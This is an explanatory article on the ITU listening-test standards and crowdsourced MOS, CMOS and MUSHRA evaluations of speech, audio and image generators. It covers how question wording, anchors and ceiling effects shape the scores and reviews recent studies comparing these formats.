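# Crowdsourced listening and viewing tests of generative models: MUSHRA, MOS scales and their reliability

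## What these tests are and where they come from

Listening and viewing tests measure the quality of sound, pictures or video by asking people to judge it. Developers of generative models, which are programs that make new speech, music, images or video from a prompt, rely on these tests to find out whether one model's output sounds or looks better than another's. Most of the judges now work from home, for pay, through websites that hand out small tasks. Telephone engineers and broadcasters devised the procedures before these models existed, to find out how badly a line or a compression program spoils a signal. Several of the difficulties with using the tests on generative models come from that original purpose.

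MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor) is a widely used procedure for comparing audio systems side by side. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes it as a standard.

### One page of a test

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare four speech generators. It has each one speak the same sentence, and it also has a recording of an actor reading that sentence. A participant opens a web page with a button marked "Reference", which plays the actor's recording. Below it are seven unnamed buttons, each with a slider that runs from 0 to 100. The slider is divided into five equal ranges labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent.

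Four of the seven buttons play the four generators' versions of the sentence. Another plays the actor's recording again. The last two play copies of that recording from which the laboratory has cut the high frequencies, so that one sounds like an old telephone call and the other only sounds dull. The computer has shuffled the buttons, and the participant can play them in any order, as often as necessary. After adjusting the sliders, the participant moves on to the next sentence.

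This layout follows ITU standard BS.1534, *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), which defines MUSHRA. Under ITU's model instructions, listeners must give at least one clip on every page a score of 100, because each page includes the unprocessed original. They don't have to score the worst clip on a page in the "bad" range.

The person judging is a rater, and each of the four generators is a system (often "condition" in the standards). A clip is one short piece of audio or video, or a single image ("stimulus" in the standards). An item is the sentence that all four generators read; for an image generator, it would be a text prompt. A page is one screen with all the clips for one item ("trial" in the standards). The actor's labelled recording is the reference, and its unlabelled copy is the hidden reference. The two dulled copies are anchors,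 which mark a low and a middle point on the scale so that readers of the results can see what kind of sound earned a low score in that test.

Researchers recruit raters through crowdsourcing platforms, websites such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. A researcher posts a task there and pays each person who completes it.

Laboratories usually report the mean rating for each system. When the ratings come from a five-point scale, from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent, this mean is called the mean opinion score (MOS). Most MOS figures come from absolute category rating (ACR), a simpler test than MUSHRA in which the rater hears one clip at a time, usually with no reference, and picks one of the five labels. The term MOS is also used for scores that don't come from listeners, so ITU (2016) published terminology to distinguish listeners' scores from those predicted by computer models and those calculated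 by network planners.

A mean from 25 raters is only an estimate of the mean that many thousands would give. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate may be. The formula in ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) for the margin on either side of the mean is

$$\delta = 1.96 \times \frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of raters and $S$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores scatter. If 25 raters give a system a mean of 72 with a standard deviation of 15, the margin is 1.96 × 15 / 5, or about 5.9, and the interval runs from roughly 66 to 78. With 100 raters the margin would halve. On ITU's reading, the mean from the test has a 95% probability of lying within this margin of the mean that a very large number of raters would give, provided that the scores follow a suitable distribution.

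The margin accounts only for chance in who took part. A misleading question would shift the scores from the 25 raters and from the many thousands alike, without widening the interval. The 72 applies only to the test that produced it because, according to the ITU, scores depend on the range of quality in the test. The ITU therefore advises against reading most scores as absolute values.

### The family of standards

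The oldest standard behind these tests is BT.500, a television standard that the ITU first issued in 1974 and has revised fifteen times since. Much of it covers viewing conditions, such as room lighting, screen brightness and viewing distance. MUSHRA uses the same scale, labelled with five words, that BT.500 uses for pictures.

The central document for telephone speech is ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), better known as P.800 and still in force. The 1993 version already included the ACR listening test and a conversation test, in which people judge a circuit by talking over it. The 1996 revision added comparison category rating, in which listeners hear two clips and rate the difference between them. The average of these ratings is called a comparison MOS, or CMOS.

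Speech researchers adopted the simplest of these methods, MOS. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025), the first Blizzard Challenge, in 2005, established it as the standard way to evaluate how natural synthetic speech sounds. The challenge compares speech generators from many research teams in a single listening test. Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, has led it since 2007.

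In the 1990s, broadcasters wanted to use codecs, programs that compress sound into fewer bits for sending or storage and then rebuild it, but the best codecs did damage so slight that an ordinary listener would miss it. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (ITU, 2015), known as BS.1116 and first published in 1994, describes a test for finding such damage. The listener can switch freely between three versions of an excerpt. Version A is openly labelled as the original. One of B and C is the original again, and the other has been through the codec. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 for an imperceptible difference down to 1.0 for a very annoying one. ITU calls for expert listeners and suggests training them for up to three hours before grading, then using a statistical check to exclude the data of anyone who was only guessing.

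Internet audio was later sent at data rates so low that everyone could hear the damage. BS.1116 was poorly suited to testing it because it separates systems badly at the bottom of its scale. The European Broadcasting Union tried the telephone methods on broadcast material and found that none combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference and narrow confidence intervals from a panel of reasonable size. ITU issued MUSHRA in 2001 to fill this gap and revised it in 2003, 2014 and 2015.

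MUSHRA added the ability to compare several systems on one page. If raters compare systems X and Y only with the original, both may seem far from it, and the difference between X and Y can go unnoticed. Raters who can switch directly between X and Y may well agree on which is better. In the preamble to its 2015 text, the ITU also complains that people often use the name MUSHRA for tests that have neither a reference nor anchors.

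The newest of these standards is ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), or P.808, which replaced a first version from 2018. Raters connect through an online platform and judge speech on their own devices, wherever they are. ITU (2021) presents such tests as a complement to laboratory tests. The Blizzard Challenge first tried paid listeners from Mechanical Turk in 2010, eight years before the first version of the standard.

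The ITU's MUSHRA standard calls for experienced listeners, compulsory training, a controlled room, and either headphones for everyone or loudspeakers for everyone, which is nearly the opposite of crowdsourced conditions. A crowdsourced MUSHRA test therefore uses the standard's rating page but follows the tradition of a different standard in choosing its raters.

### Judging a codec and judging a generator

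ITU (2019), in its guidance on choosing a sound test, states that a codec should ideally be transparent, meaning that nobody can hear a difference between its input and its output. The input is therefore the right answer, known before the test begins, and it serves as the reference. Raters grade "basic audio quality", which covers any difference they detect between a clip and the reference.

Under BS.1116, a listener who thinks the processed clip sounds better than the original must treat the improvement as a perceptible but not annoying difference and grade it between 4.0 and 4.9, below the original's 5.0. This is reasonable for a broadcaster, because a codec that brightens a dull violin has changed the musician's sound, even if the result is pleasant.

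A speech generator starts from text, which does not determine how the speech should sound. King gives the example "I like apples", where a speaker can stress any of the three words and the text doesn't indicate which. Older generators learned an average reading, which may not match anything a person would say, and their speech tended to sound muffled, with a flat melody. Recent ones draw one reading at random from the many they have learned. The actor's recording of the ferry sentence is therefore one of many correct readings. A generator that stresses "last" where the actor stressed "six" has not made a mistake, but a rater following the codec rule would have to mark it down because it differs audibly from the reference.

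Random drawing also means that a generator can produce two different clips from the same sentence, so a single clip per sentence is only a sample of what the system does. A codec with fixed settings normally produces the same output from the same input each time. Image and music prompts usually constrain the output even less than a sentence to be spoken does. For example, many different pictures would satisfy a request for a red bicycle against a wall.

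How badly the codec assumption fails depends on the task. Many speech generators end in a vocoder, a component that turns an intermediate description of a sound into the sound itself. An experimenter can extract that description from a real recording, run the vocoder on it and compare the result with the recording. The recording is the right answer, so MUSHRA applies much as ITU wrote it. Speech editing, where a program replaces a few words in a recording, is a mixed case because the untouched words should stay as they were but the new ones have no original. In voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, King finds no agreed definition of what the program should keep and what it should change. The assumption barely holds for speech made from text alone, or for most music and images.

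The ITU has a separate standard, BS.2132, for sound tests where fidelity to a reference is impossible or irrelevant. But speech researchers have mostly used MUSHRA, which Henter and colleagues first applied to synthetic speech in 2012. King recommends it to anyone who wants a single replacement for MOS, though a suite of methods would be better. MUSHRA is attractive because listeners compare systems explicitly on one page, which does not require the output to be identical to the input.

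Generators also differ from codecs in that their output can sound flawless and still be wrong. The damage that worried broadcasters was audible as dullness or distortion, so if a listener noticed nothing wrong, little probably was. A speech generator can say "ten past five" for "ten past six" in a clear and pleasant voice. King describes this kind of failure in Parler, which generates speech from a text and a written description of the voice. Parler occasionally departs from the text, and its voice still varied from clip to clip after further training on recordings of a single speaker. Researchers usually deal with wrong words by running every clip through speech recognition and discarding those that do not match the text, though King says they rarely report doing so. When they have filtered clips this way, the published score measures the generator and the filter together.

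Errors in generated voices can be just as hard to notice. VALL-E, a system that imitates a speaker from a three-second sample, failed to reproduce Scottish accents in its demonstration clips. Such speech may well sound like a real person, but not like the one in the sample. Accents can also shift in the middle of an utterance, which is hard to notice in the short, isolated sentences that testers favour.

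An attentive rater who has just heard the actor say "six" in the open reference will catch a clip that says "five". But the rater may also mark down a generator that read the sentence well, just because its stress or pace differs from the actor's. A laboratory that removes the reference to make the test fairer loses this check on the words, so it has to supply the text or ask about words and voice separately.

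Automatic measures have not replaced raters, because programs that predict listeners' scores learn from past ratings. King reports that these programs become less reliable on kinds of speech that those ratings did not include. Each new generation of models tends to produce such speech, so laboratories still need people to judge at least some of it.

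## Choosing the question and the rating format

The question raters are asked and the rating format both change the scores, and sometimes they change which system ranks first.

### What to ask

Speech researchers usually ask listeners how natural a clip sounds. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, call the term underspecified because a listener's impression depends on context and personal taste. They add that papers often report "naturalness" when the raters answered a differently worded question. A rater could reasonably take "natural" to mean free of buzzing, like a living person, like a native speaker, or right for the occasion. The vague word did little harm when synthetic speech tended to fail on all of these at once, but a good system can now pass on one and fail on another.

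Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, measured how much two of these meanings differ. In role-played calls, trained actors improvised 120 replies of 8 to 30 words each as representatives of airlines, banks, hotels and similar businesses. Six commercial speech systems (from Cartesia, Deepgram, ElevenLabs, Google, OpenAI and Rime) spoke the same words from a transcript. For each actor, the researchers randomly drew one of each system's eight stock voices, matching the actor's sex where they knew it. They passed all the audio, including the actors' recordings, through a simulated telephone line to even out differences in sound quality.

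For each choice, a rater heard the customer's last remark, then Agent A's reply, then the same reply from Agent B, and picked one agent. Half the raters answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other half answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Both groups heard the same pairs. In one study the agents came from two different systems (455 raters, 13,649 choices). In the other, one agent was the actor (199 raters, 5,868 choices).

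The systems ranked differently on the two questions. Rime's chance of winning against an average system fell from 68% on human-likeness to 49% on preference, and Deepgram's fell from 55% to 40%. Google's rose from 33% to 49%, so Rime was clearly ahead of Google on human-likeness but tied with it on preference. ElevenLabs also gained, from 51% to 61%, but that change could be due to chance. Cartesia came first on preference and nearly tied with Rime at the top on human-likeness, while OpenAI came last on both.

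Erratic choices alone do not explain why the two questions gave different results. Raters may have chosen more erratically on preference because it is a matter of taste, but that would pull every system towards 50% without changing the order. Girard and colleagues found that the systems' strengths on one question were not proportional to their strengths on the other, as they would be if only the noise differed. Deepgram also crossed from above 50% to below it, which noise alone would not produce.

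When comparing systems with actors, raters chose the system in 19% of pairs on human-likeness and 36% on preference. Every system lost clearly to the actors on human-likeness, but on preference raters chose Cartesia about as often as the actors (49% of the time, with an interval from 42% to 57%). The proportionality check covered only comparisons between systems, so part of the rise from 19% to 36% could come from raters agreeing less about whom they would like to talk to than about who sounds human. The actors also knew what the call was about, whereas the systems received a single line of text, and no rater talked to an actor or a system.

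The spread between voices within a system was 0.82 times the spread between systems on human-likeness and 0.73 times on preference. Deepgram's voices varied widely in human-likeness and Google's hardly at all. A test with one voice per system therefore can't separate the effect of the system from that of the voice. The choice of question also affects what a developer would improve. Raters favoured faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses on both questions, but they favoured more varied pitch only when choosing whom to talk to.

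Whether a more human-like voice is also more convincing depends on its role. Woszczyk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Is Natural Always Appropriate?*, had 150 raters score clips from five speech systems and from human speakers on how human-like each clip sounded and how convincing the voice would be in five roles. After pilot studies, the researchers had replaced "appropriate" with "convincing" because it was clearer to raters. The rank correlation between the two scores, which can run from -1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders), was 0.47 for an actor, 0.40 for someone chatting, 0.38 for a reader, 0.08 for an animated character and -0.44 for an AI assistant. Kokoro, a small model with an even delivery, did well as an assistant despite scoring low on human-likeness. Perhaps people expect an assistant to sound a little robotic.

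That study has two weaknesses that the customer-service experiment avoids. Each system had only one voice, and the same raters gave both kinds of score, so one judgment may have influenced the other. Raters also agreed little about which of the systems' clips were convincing, with agreement of 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, it is hard to attribute a correlation that falls from 0.47 to -0.44 as the role changes to the choice of a single voice.

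Smaller changes in wording also affect ratings. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) cleaned up recordings of English sentences spoken by 20 Japanese learners and 4 Americans. They then made three more versions of each with software that takes speech apart and rebuilds it. The 320 raters scored the clips from 1 to 5, each under one of four instructions. When asked how natural the speech sounded, native English speakers gave the Americans' cleaned recordings 4.28 and the Japanese learners' 2.75. When asked how human-like it sounded, they gave 3.95 and 2.89. All of these speakers were human, so the remaining gap of about one point shows that raters mark down an accent even when asked only how human the speech sounds.

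The four versions ranked in mostly the same order under all four instructions, but the distances between them changed. When Japanese raters judged the Japanese speakers on human-likeness, the versions scored from 3.06 to 3.65. When the instruction was to judge the speech "as non-native speech", the scores ranged only from 2.97 to 3.10. Raters told to make allowances for an accent apparently did the same for damaged sound. A laboratory that used that wording would have had trouble finding any difference between the programs.

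A vague question can be split into more specific ones. *Kanade* (2026), a paper on a speech encoding method, tested speech quality separately from intonation and rhythm. In the quality test, raters judged robotic artefacts, muffled sound and slurred words, and were told to ignore emotion, speed and intonation. In the other test, they judged melody, stress and pauses, and ignored static or buzzing. Running two tests costs twice as much, but ITU's MUSHRA standard allows only one attribute per page, because raters who answer several questions about the same clip can become overburdened or confused.

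### Labels, steps and instructions

Five-point scales differ in whether each point has a label, whether raters may give half points, and what the instructions tell raters to pay attention to. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the labels, step size or instructions, and those that did used different ones. In many papers it was unclear whether raters had judged naturalness or overall quality. The distinction matters because human recordings in the surveyed papers scored higher on average for quality than for naturalness. Kirkland and colleagues also ran their own tests on a single set of clips. Changing the step size or the instructions shifted the MOS of some systems but not all, so a reader cannot correct for the change by adding a constant.

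Other details of the procedure can even reverse the ranking of two systems. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, found that Mechanical Turk workers with no qualifications preferred the speech generator FastSpeech 2 to Tacotron 2, while workers who had passed a listening test preferred Tacotron 2.

Reporting has improved little. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still complain that many papers cite MOS without defining the scale or stating whether raters judged naturalness or quality. Cooper and colleagues ask reviewers to insist that papers report the exact question and the scale's range and increments. They also advise against comparing a MOS with one from another paper, so researchers who want to compare their system with a rival should include the rival in their own test.

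### Rating one clip at a time

ACR, in which people rate one clip at a time, is the format behind most MOS figures and takes the least effort to run. Each rating requires one listen, no reference recording is needed, and a lab can add a system without retesting the old ones. *Location, Location* (2021), a paper on evaluating the rhythm and melody of synthetic speech, describes MOS tests as quicker and less mentally tiring than ranking tasks such as MUSHRA.

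*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) describes the drawbacks of the low-cost five-point test. Five steps are too coarse for small flaws, and the end labels, "bad" and "excellent", cover a wider range of quality than the labels between them. Raters' idea of excellent also shifts as they get used to better systems, so the same score may mean something different today than it did three years ago. Without the original to hear, raters can miss a wrong word or an altered voice. The ratings are also not really absolute, since raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale whatever the quality of the clips.

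Degradation category rating, which P.800 also describes, adds a reference to the same routine. The rater hears the original and then the processed clip, and rates the damage from 5 (inaudible) to 1 (very annoying). This takes about twice as much listening per rating as ACR, but it lets the rater hear when a voice or word has changed. Other researchers have recommended the format for neural codecs. But according to Lechler and Balić, those researchers also found it less sensitive than MUSHRA, and its scores bunch at the top when quality is high. For speech made from text alone, it wrongly treats one reading of a sentence as the right one, as described earlier.

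### Comparing clips directly

In CMOS, raters score the difference between two clips, usually on a scale from -3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). One clip is often a human recording, which then serves as the zero point.

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, collected MOS and CMOS for the same 20 speech generators. They recruited 200 raters through Prolific and asked them about naturalness in both parts. For MOS, each page held five clips, including one human recording, and raters scored each clip from 1 to 5. For CMOS, each rater made 18 comparisons between a human recording and one system's clip. The session also had a third part, on whether the voice matched the intended speaker. It took a median of 32 minutes and paid $10, so the 11,846 ratings cost roughly $2,000, or 17 cents each, before the platform's fees.

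MOS and CMOS ranked different systems first. E2-TTS led on MOS with 3.41, just ahead of Vevo with 3.36, but on CMOS Vevo scored +0.08 and E2-TTS -0.23. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the swap may be chance. The discrepancy between Vevo and the human recordings is more serious. The recordings scored 3.70 on MOS, clearly above Vevo, but raters heard no difference on average when they compared the two directly. Vevo's developers could therefore claim to have matched human speech based on CMOS, but not based on MOS.

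Paired choice is simpler still because the rater just picks one of two clips, as in the customer-service experiment, and has no scale to interpret. Cooper and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons can reveal finer differences than MOS tests. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, add that MOS can vary a good deal with the test material, and that forced choices can in principle reduce this problem. Their forced-choice methods include best-worst scaling, in which raters pick the best and worst clips from a small set.

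Six systems make 15 pairs, and 20 systems make 190. Girard and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by using each reply in only six of the 15 pairs, while every pair of systems still met 48 times over the whole test. They also played each pair in both orders to different raters, in case people favour whichever clip comes first. They paid $3.33 for a session of about 20 minutes with up to 30 choices, or around 11 cents a choice. Choices between two systems don't show how good either system is, so two dreadful systems can split the vote as evenly as two excellent ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which Girard and colleagues used, turns the choices into distances between systems, but it cannot recover their absolute quality.

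MUSHRA combines comparison with a scale. ITU has observed that listeners first estimate quality roughly, then sort the clips, and only then grade them. The slider grades show how far apart the sorted clips are in quality. ITU also expects a MUSHRA test to take much less time than its older test for small impairments.

Every page of a MUSHRA test must include all the systems, which limits how many a test can compare. ITU recommends no more than 12 clips on a page, and Lechler and Balić report that five or six worked best in their own crowdsourced tests to avoid tiring raters. A hidden reference and ITU's two anchors take up three of those places, which leaves two or three for systems. Dropping an anchor makes room for one more. Adding a system later means running the whole test again, because the old scores came from pages without it.

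*GS-Codec* (2026), a paper on a neural audio codec, compares MOS with MUSHRA on a small scale. Unpaid volunteers rated versions of ten recorded sentences for overall quality on a five-point MOS scale, and for quality "relative to the reference" on MUSHRA's sliders. One version of the codec ran at about 3 and about 6 kilobits per second. The higher rate scored better on MUSHRA, as expected. On MOS, the lower rate scored closer to human speech, although the intervals overlapped. Ten sentences are too few to settle much, but larger codec experiments, described below, gave similar results.

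### When good systems all score alike

A five-point scale saturates when raters answer "excellent" for nearly every clip from two generators. Both means end up near 5, even if listeners would notice a clear difference if they heard the clips back to back. Hiring more raters narrows the confidence interval around each mean, but it does not separate clips that already share the top label.

Yang and colleagues argue that MOS now hides the differences between the best speech systems, and Cooper and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that the basic naturalness test has become saturated. Consistent with this, three of the 20 generators in Minixhofer and colleagues' study had reported MOS or CMOS within 0.05 of human recordings, and four had reported scores above those of the recordings.

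Scores can bunch well below 5. In the tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, which included noisy recordings and children's speech, even the human recordings averaged only 3.70. E2-TTS had the highest MOS, but its interval overlapped those of the next six systems. One of the six was TorToiSe, which scored 3.22 against Vevo's 3.36, a difference well within the margins of error. In CMOS, TorToiSe scored -0.57 and Vevo +0.08, with intervals far apart, so raters could hear a difference that the five-point ratings mostly didn't show.

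MUSHRA's 100-point scale delays saturation but does not prevent it. According to the ITU standard, scores between 20 and 80 are ideal, and the results may be invalid if most of the systems score between 80 and 100. The likely reasons it lists are inexperienced listeners, test material that is too easy, and the wrong choice of test for the systems.

All three can apply to a crowdsourced test of a good speech generator. Most of the raters are inexperienced, the items are often ordinary sentences that any recent system reads well, and a generator that sounds as good as a recording should score close to the hidden reference, which ITU's instructions place at 100. For a codec, the remedy is BS.1116, which uses expert listeners, but that test does not suit speech generated from text.

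ITU's 80-point line is also a poor warning of ceiling effects when raters are untrained, because a test's ceiling is the score its raters give the hidden reference. In *GS-Codec*, the hidden reference averaged 78.6 and the strongest version of the codec averaged 77.7, each with a margin of error of about five points. Both averages were below 80, yet the raters as a group could not tell that codec from the original.

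A tie at the ceiling does not prove that two systems are equally good. The ITU accepts a finding of no difference only if the laboratory can show that its test was sensitive enough to find one, and Cooper and colleagues urge the same caution about claims that two methods are "equivalent". A laboratory that wants to separate the systems can use harder sentences, ask listeners to choose directly between them, or replace the anchor with a better-sounding one. Cisco researchers have tried replacing the anchor.

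### One system per page: MUSHRA-1S

Lechler and Balić designed MUSHRA-1S to keep MUSHRA's sensitivity without limiting how many systems can be compared. Raters judge one system at a time on MUSHRA's scale, alongside a reference and one anchor that stay the same for every system. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the reference and the anchor have fixed values.

To see whether this works, they ran each set of codecs through MUSHRA-1S, then through standard MUSHRA, then through ACR. They used the same 100 clean speech recordings and recruited raters on Prolific at $8.50 an hour. They treated the standard MUSHRA result as the truth. A pilot with about 30 ratings per clip had shown the overall mean settling after roughly six, so they collected at least six per clip for the MUSHRA-type tests and eight for ACR. (They suggest about 15 where a laboratory needs narrower intervals.)

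By these numbers, testing four systems on 100 items with six ratings each takes roughly 600 pages of standard MUSHRA, with all four systems on every page, or 2,400 shorter pages of MUSHRA-1S. Adding a fifth system takes 600 more MUSHRA-1S pages and keeps the earlier results valid, whereas a standard MUSHRA test has to be rerun. ACR takes 800 single ratings per system.

All three formats ranked three easily distinguished versions of Opus, a widely used codec, in the same order. MUSHRA-1S scores stayed within 3.4 points of standard MUSHRA, and ACR scores were slightly less spread out. The next comparison used four in-house codecs of more similar quality and a better anchor, Opus at 9 kilobits per second instead of 6. MUSHRA-1S scores were then within 0.53 points of the standard test. The difference between models C and D was significant in both MUSHRA formats but not in ACR. All three formats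 separated the other four pairs, but none separated B from C. ACR therefore seems somewhat less sensitive, and its confidence intervals were also much wider.

ACR did worse near the top of the scale. Lechler and Balić tested four strong neural codecs (Stablecodec, BigCodec, ESC and DAC), first with the low anchor and then with the high one. In the test with the high anchor, ACR could not distinguish any codec from its neighbour in the ranking. MUSHRA-1S did not differ significantly from standard MUSHRA for any of the four.

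Raising the anchor's quality lowered the codecs' scores and widened the gaps between ESC, Stablecodec and BigCodec, probably because raters no longer had an obviously bad clip that made the others sound fine. But the gap between the top two codecs, BigCodec and DAC, narrowed. Lechler and Balić think the likely cause was the reference, which contained higher frequencies than any codec clip in the test and so contrasted starkly with both.

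With the low anchor, MUSHRA-1S rated Stablecodec below ESC, as ACR did, but standard MUSHRA rated it above. The researchers ruled out the number of ratings, outlying raters, the raters' location and the test setup as causes, and the reason remains unknown. The disagreement persisted after they collected more ratings for the standard test and ran MUSHRA-1S again for both codecs. With the high anchor, MUSHRA-1S agreed with the standard test and rated Stablecodec above ESC.

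Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortion in the low anchor influenced the raters. That would explain the MUSHRA-1S results but not the ACR results, because ACR raters scored each clip with no anchor beside it. They did hear one clip of the low anchor's quality during the session, as an attention check. If a fixed anchor used for years happens to reverse the order of two systems, repeated tests will reproduce the mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong order look correct.

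The agreement between MUSHRA-1S and standard MUSHRA comes partly from the experimental design. Both formats use the same scale, reference and anchor, and the rescaling makes their scores match at both ends, so only the scores in between test the agreement. All the systems tested were codecs, so the experiments don't show how well MUSHRA-1S would work on speech generated from text alone.

### Matching the format to the purpose

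The table below assumes that the laboratory has already chosen a question and tested its wording on a few raters, because no rating format makes up for a vague question.

| Purpose | Format | How to set it up | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a few close systems | Paired choice, or MUSHRA with all the systems on one page | Use difficult items. In MUSHRA, choose an anchor only a little worse than the systems. | Paired choice gives no level of quality. In MUSHRA, systems level with the hidden reference have hit the ceiling. |
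| Tracking many systems over time | MUSHRA-1S; ACR if the systems differ widely | Keep the items, reference and anchor fixed, and retest an old system in each round. | The anchor may favour one kind of fault. ACR scores drift as raters' expectations rise. |
| Checking fidelity to a source, as with a codec or vocoder | MUSHRA with an open reference; degradation rating if there are too many systems for one page | Ask about any difference from the source, including the voice and the words. | Both saturate when the damage is slight, and BS.1116 then needs expert listeners. |
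| Comparing a generator with human speakers | Paired choice or CMOS against recordings | Ask about the intended use as well as human-likeness, and sample several voices per system. | A tie on preference does not mean that raters took the system for a person. |

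## Building a MUSHRA page

A designer who follows ITU's MUSHRA standard chooses the audio items first, because they determine whether the test can find a difference, for example among eight codecs that a laboratory wants to compare.

### Items and clips

ITU asks for critical items, which are recordings that strain the systems in the test. No recording strains every codec, so a small group of expert listeners has to pick items from a larger collection by trying candidates on all eight systems. The laboratory must also report how they chose. Sporer and Dick, in *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, describe a collection that includes castanets, a glockenspiel, an accordion, and speech in English and German. The items must be material that a broadcaster might transmit, so ITU rules out synthetic signals built to break one codec. It also warns against content attractive or wearisome enough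 to distract listeners from the flaws in the audio.

A test that uses only easy items can miss a weakness entirely. *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* (Lechler and Wojcicki, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares Opus with DRED, a neural extension of Opus that helps to cover for lost data. On clean speech, Prolific raters gave DRED at about 1 kilobit per second 62.3 points out of 100, and Opus at 6 kilobits per second 24.0. On speech with mild to moderate noise and echo, where the raters used degradation category rating instead, Opus scored higher, with 3.0 out of 5 against 2.7 for DRED. The different rating format alone is unlikely to explain the reversal of a 38-point gap.

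ITU suggests using about one and a half times as many items as systems, with a minimum of five, so a test of eight codecs would need about 12. Some researchers don't search for difficult items. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026) used eight recordings drawn at random from a standard speech collection. Its codec beat the official version of Mimi by 21 points, so the test had little need for more difficult ones, but two closer systems might have tied on the same recordings.

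Each clip should last about 10 seconds and preferably no more than 12. Longer clips tire listeners and tend to vary more, so a listener may score the beginning, the end, or whichever stretch they repeated. ITU allows longer clips for cases such as a sound that moves slowly around the room, if the laboratory justifies the length in the report. Because many codecs use more bits for some moments than for others, ITU also advises running a longer passage through the codec and cutting the clip out afterwards.

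Before the test, skilled listeners adjust the loudness of the excerpts by ear until they agree, so that participants don't need to change the volume between excerpts. During a session, a listener may turn the volume up or down by at most 4 decibels, but not in the middle of an item. Nobody can enforce these limits online, but a laboratory can still equalize the loudness of the files. *LILAC* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a neural speech codec, set the clips for its crowdsourced test to the same measured loudness.

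### The page and the training

With eight codecs, each page has 11 clips to score: one from each codec, the hidden reference, and the low and middle anchors. The open reference adds a twelfth button. The ITU recommends no more than 12 clips to score, which leaves room for nine codecs. A laboratory testing more than nine has to divide the codecs among different pages and report in detail how it did so. The 12 items in the example make 12 pages and 132 scores per listener. Hearing everything once takes 24 minutes.

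Listeners can switch between clips at any time and loop any section at least half a second long. At each switch, the software fades the old clip out over 5 milliseconds, then fades the new one in over another 5. An abrupt cut would make any change in tone colour stand out, and listeners might use that to recognise a clip instead of judging how it sounds.

The sliders are typically at least 10 centimetres long. ITU recommends that only the slider for the clip now playing should move. Some listeners play two clips in a row and then score the first, and on a page with 11 sliders they can easily move the wrong one. The page should also show clearly which clip is playing, with colours and brightness that work for colour-blind listeners.

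Each page contains one question. If the laboratory also wants scores for stereo image or timbre, it collects the basic audio quality scores first.

Listeners must complete training in which they hear all the test's excerpts over the full range of quality and practise with the sliders. The laboratory discards the practice scores. Listeners may describe distortions to one another but may not discuss how they would score them. Most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to distortions the more often they hear them, so without training a listener might score the last page more harshly than the first.

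### What the hidden reference and the anchors do

The reference fixes the top of the scale for raters, and a hidden copy of it serves as a control for the analyst. In a test of slight damage, the analyst can use the hidden copy to check whether a listener hears the damage at all. ITU considers it unnecessary for that purpose in MUSHRA, where the damage is usually obvious. The hidden copy's score is still useful, because a gap between it and the scores of the processed clips is evidence that listeners were grading the damage.

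When a codec comes very close to the original, some listeners give the codec 100 and mark the hidden reference down. Sporer and Dick point out that the hidden reference can then average below 100. Careless rating has the same effect, so the cause isn't clear from a low average alone. Analysts also use a rater's scores for the hidden reference and the middle anchor to decide whether to keep that rater's data.

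The anchors give raters examples of poor and middling sound. Without them, raters who habitually spread their scores over the whole scale might rate the weakest of eight good codecs "bad". The anchors also give the analyst two reference points whose sound anyone can reproduce. The ITU took the 3.5 kHz cut-off from the circuits broadcasters' staff used to coordinate a programme, and the 7 kHz cut-off from those that carried commentary. It specifies the 3.5 kHz filter closely enough that two laboratories should end up with nearly the same anchor. At 4 kHz, for instance, the filter must weaken the sound by at least 25 decibels.

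In an example from Sporer and Dick, eight listeners gave the low anchor about 25 and the middle anchor, a recording with nothing above 7 kHz, about 50. The systems were copies of a recording that had gone through the same codec different numbers of times, and they scored from 92 down to 40. The worst copy therefore sounded worse to the listeners than the middle anchor. Anchor scores vary between tests, and in the one by Yi and colleagues they averaged 29.2 and 60.0.

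### Changes for online raters

Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, adapted the MUSHRA page for paid online raters. They compared four codecs, two neural and two traditional, on 40 recordings of clean English speech. Different changes have different kinds of support.

| Feature | ITU | Lechler and colleagues | Basis for the change |
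|---|---|---|---|
| Clips to score per page | At most 12 | At most 6 | Their own experience |
| Clip length | About 10 seconds | 6.4 seconds on average | Their judgement that a short stretch is easier to concentrate on |
| Looping | Allowed | Removed | An earlier study, in which non-experts looped less than experts |
| Anchors | Low-pass copies at 3.5 and 7 kHz | One, Opus at 6 kilobits per second | Comments from raters in a pilot |
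| Practice | All the excerpts, over the full range of quality | One page, with up to three attempts | A practical adaptation for short online sessions |

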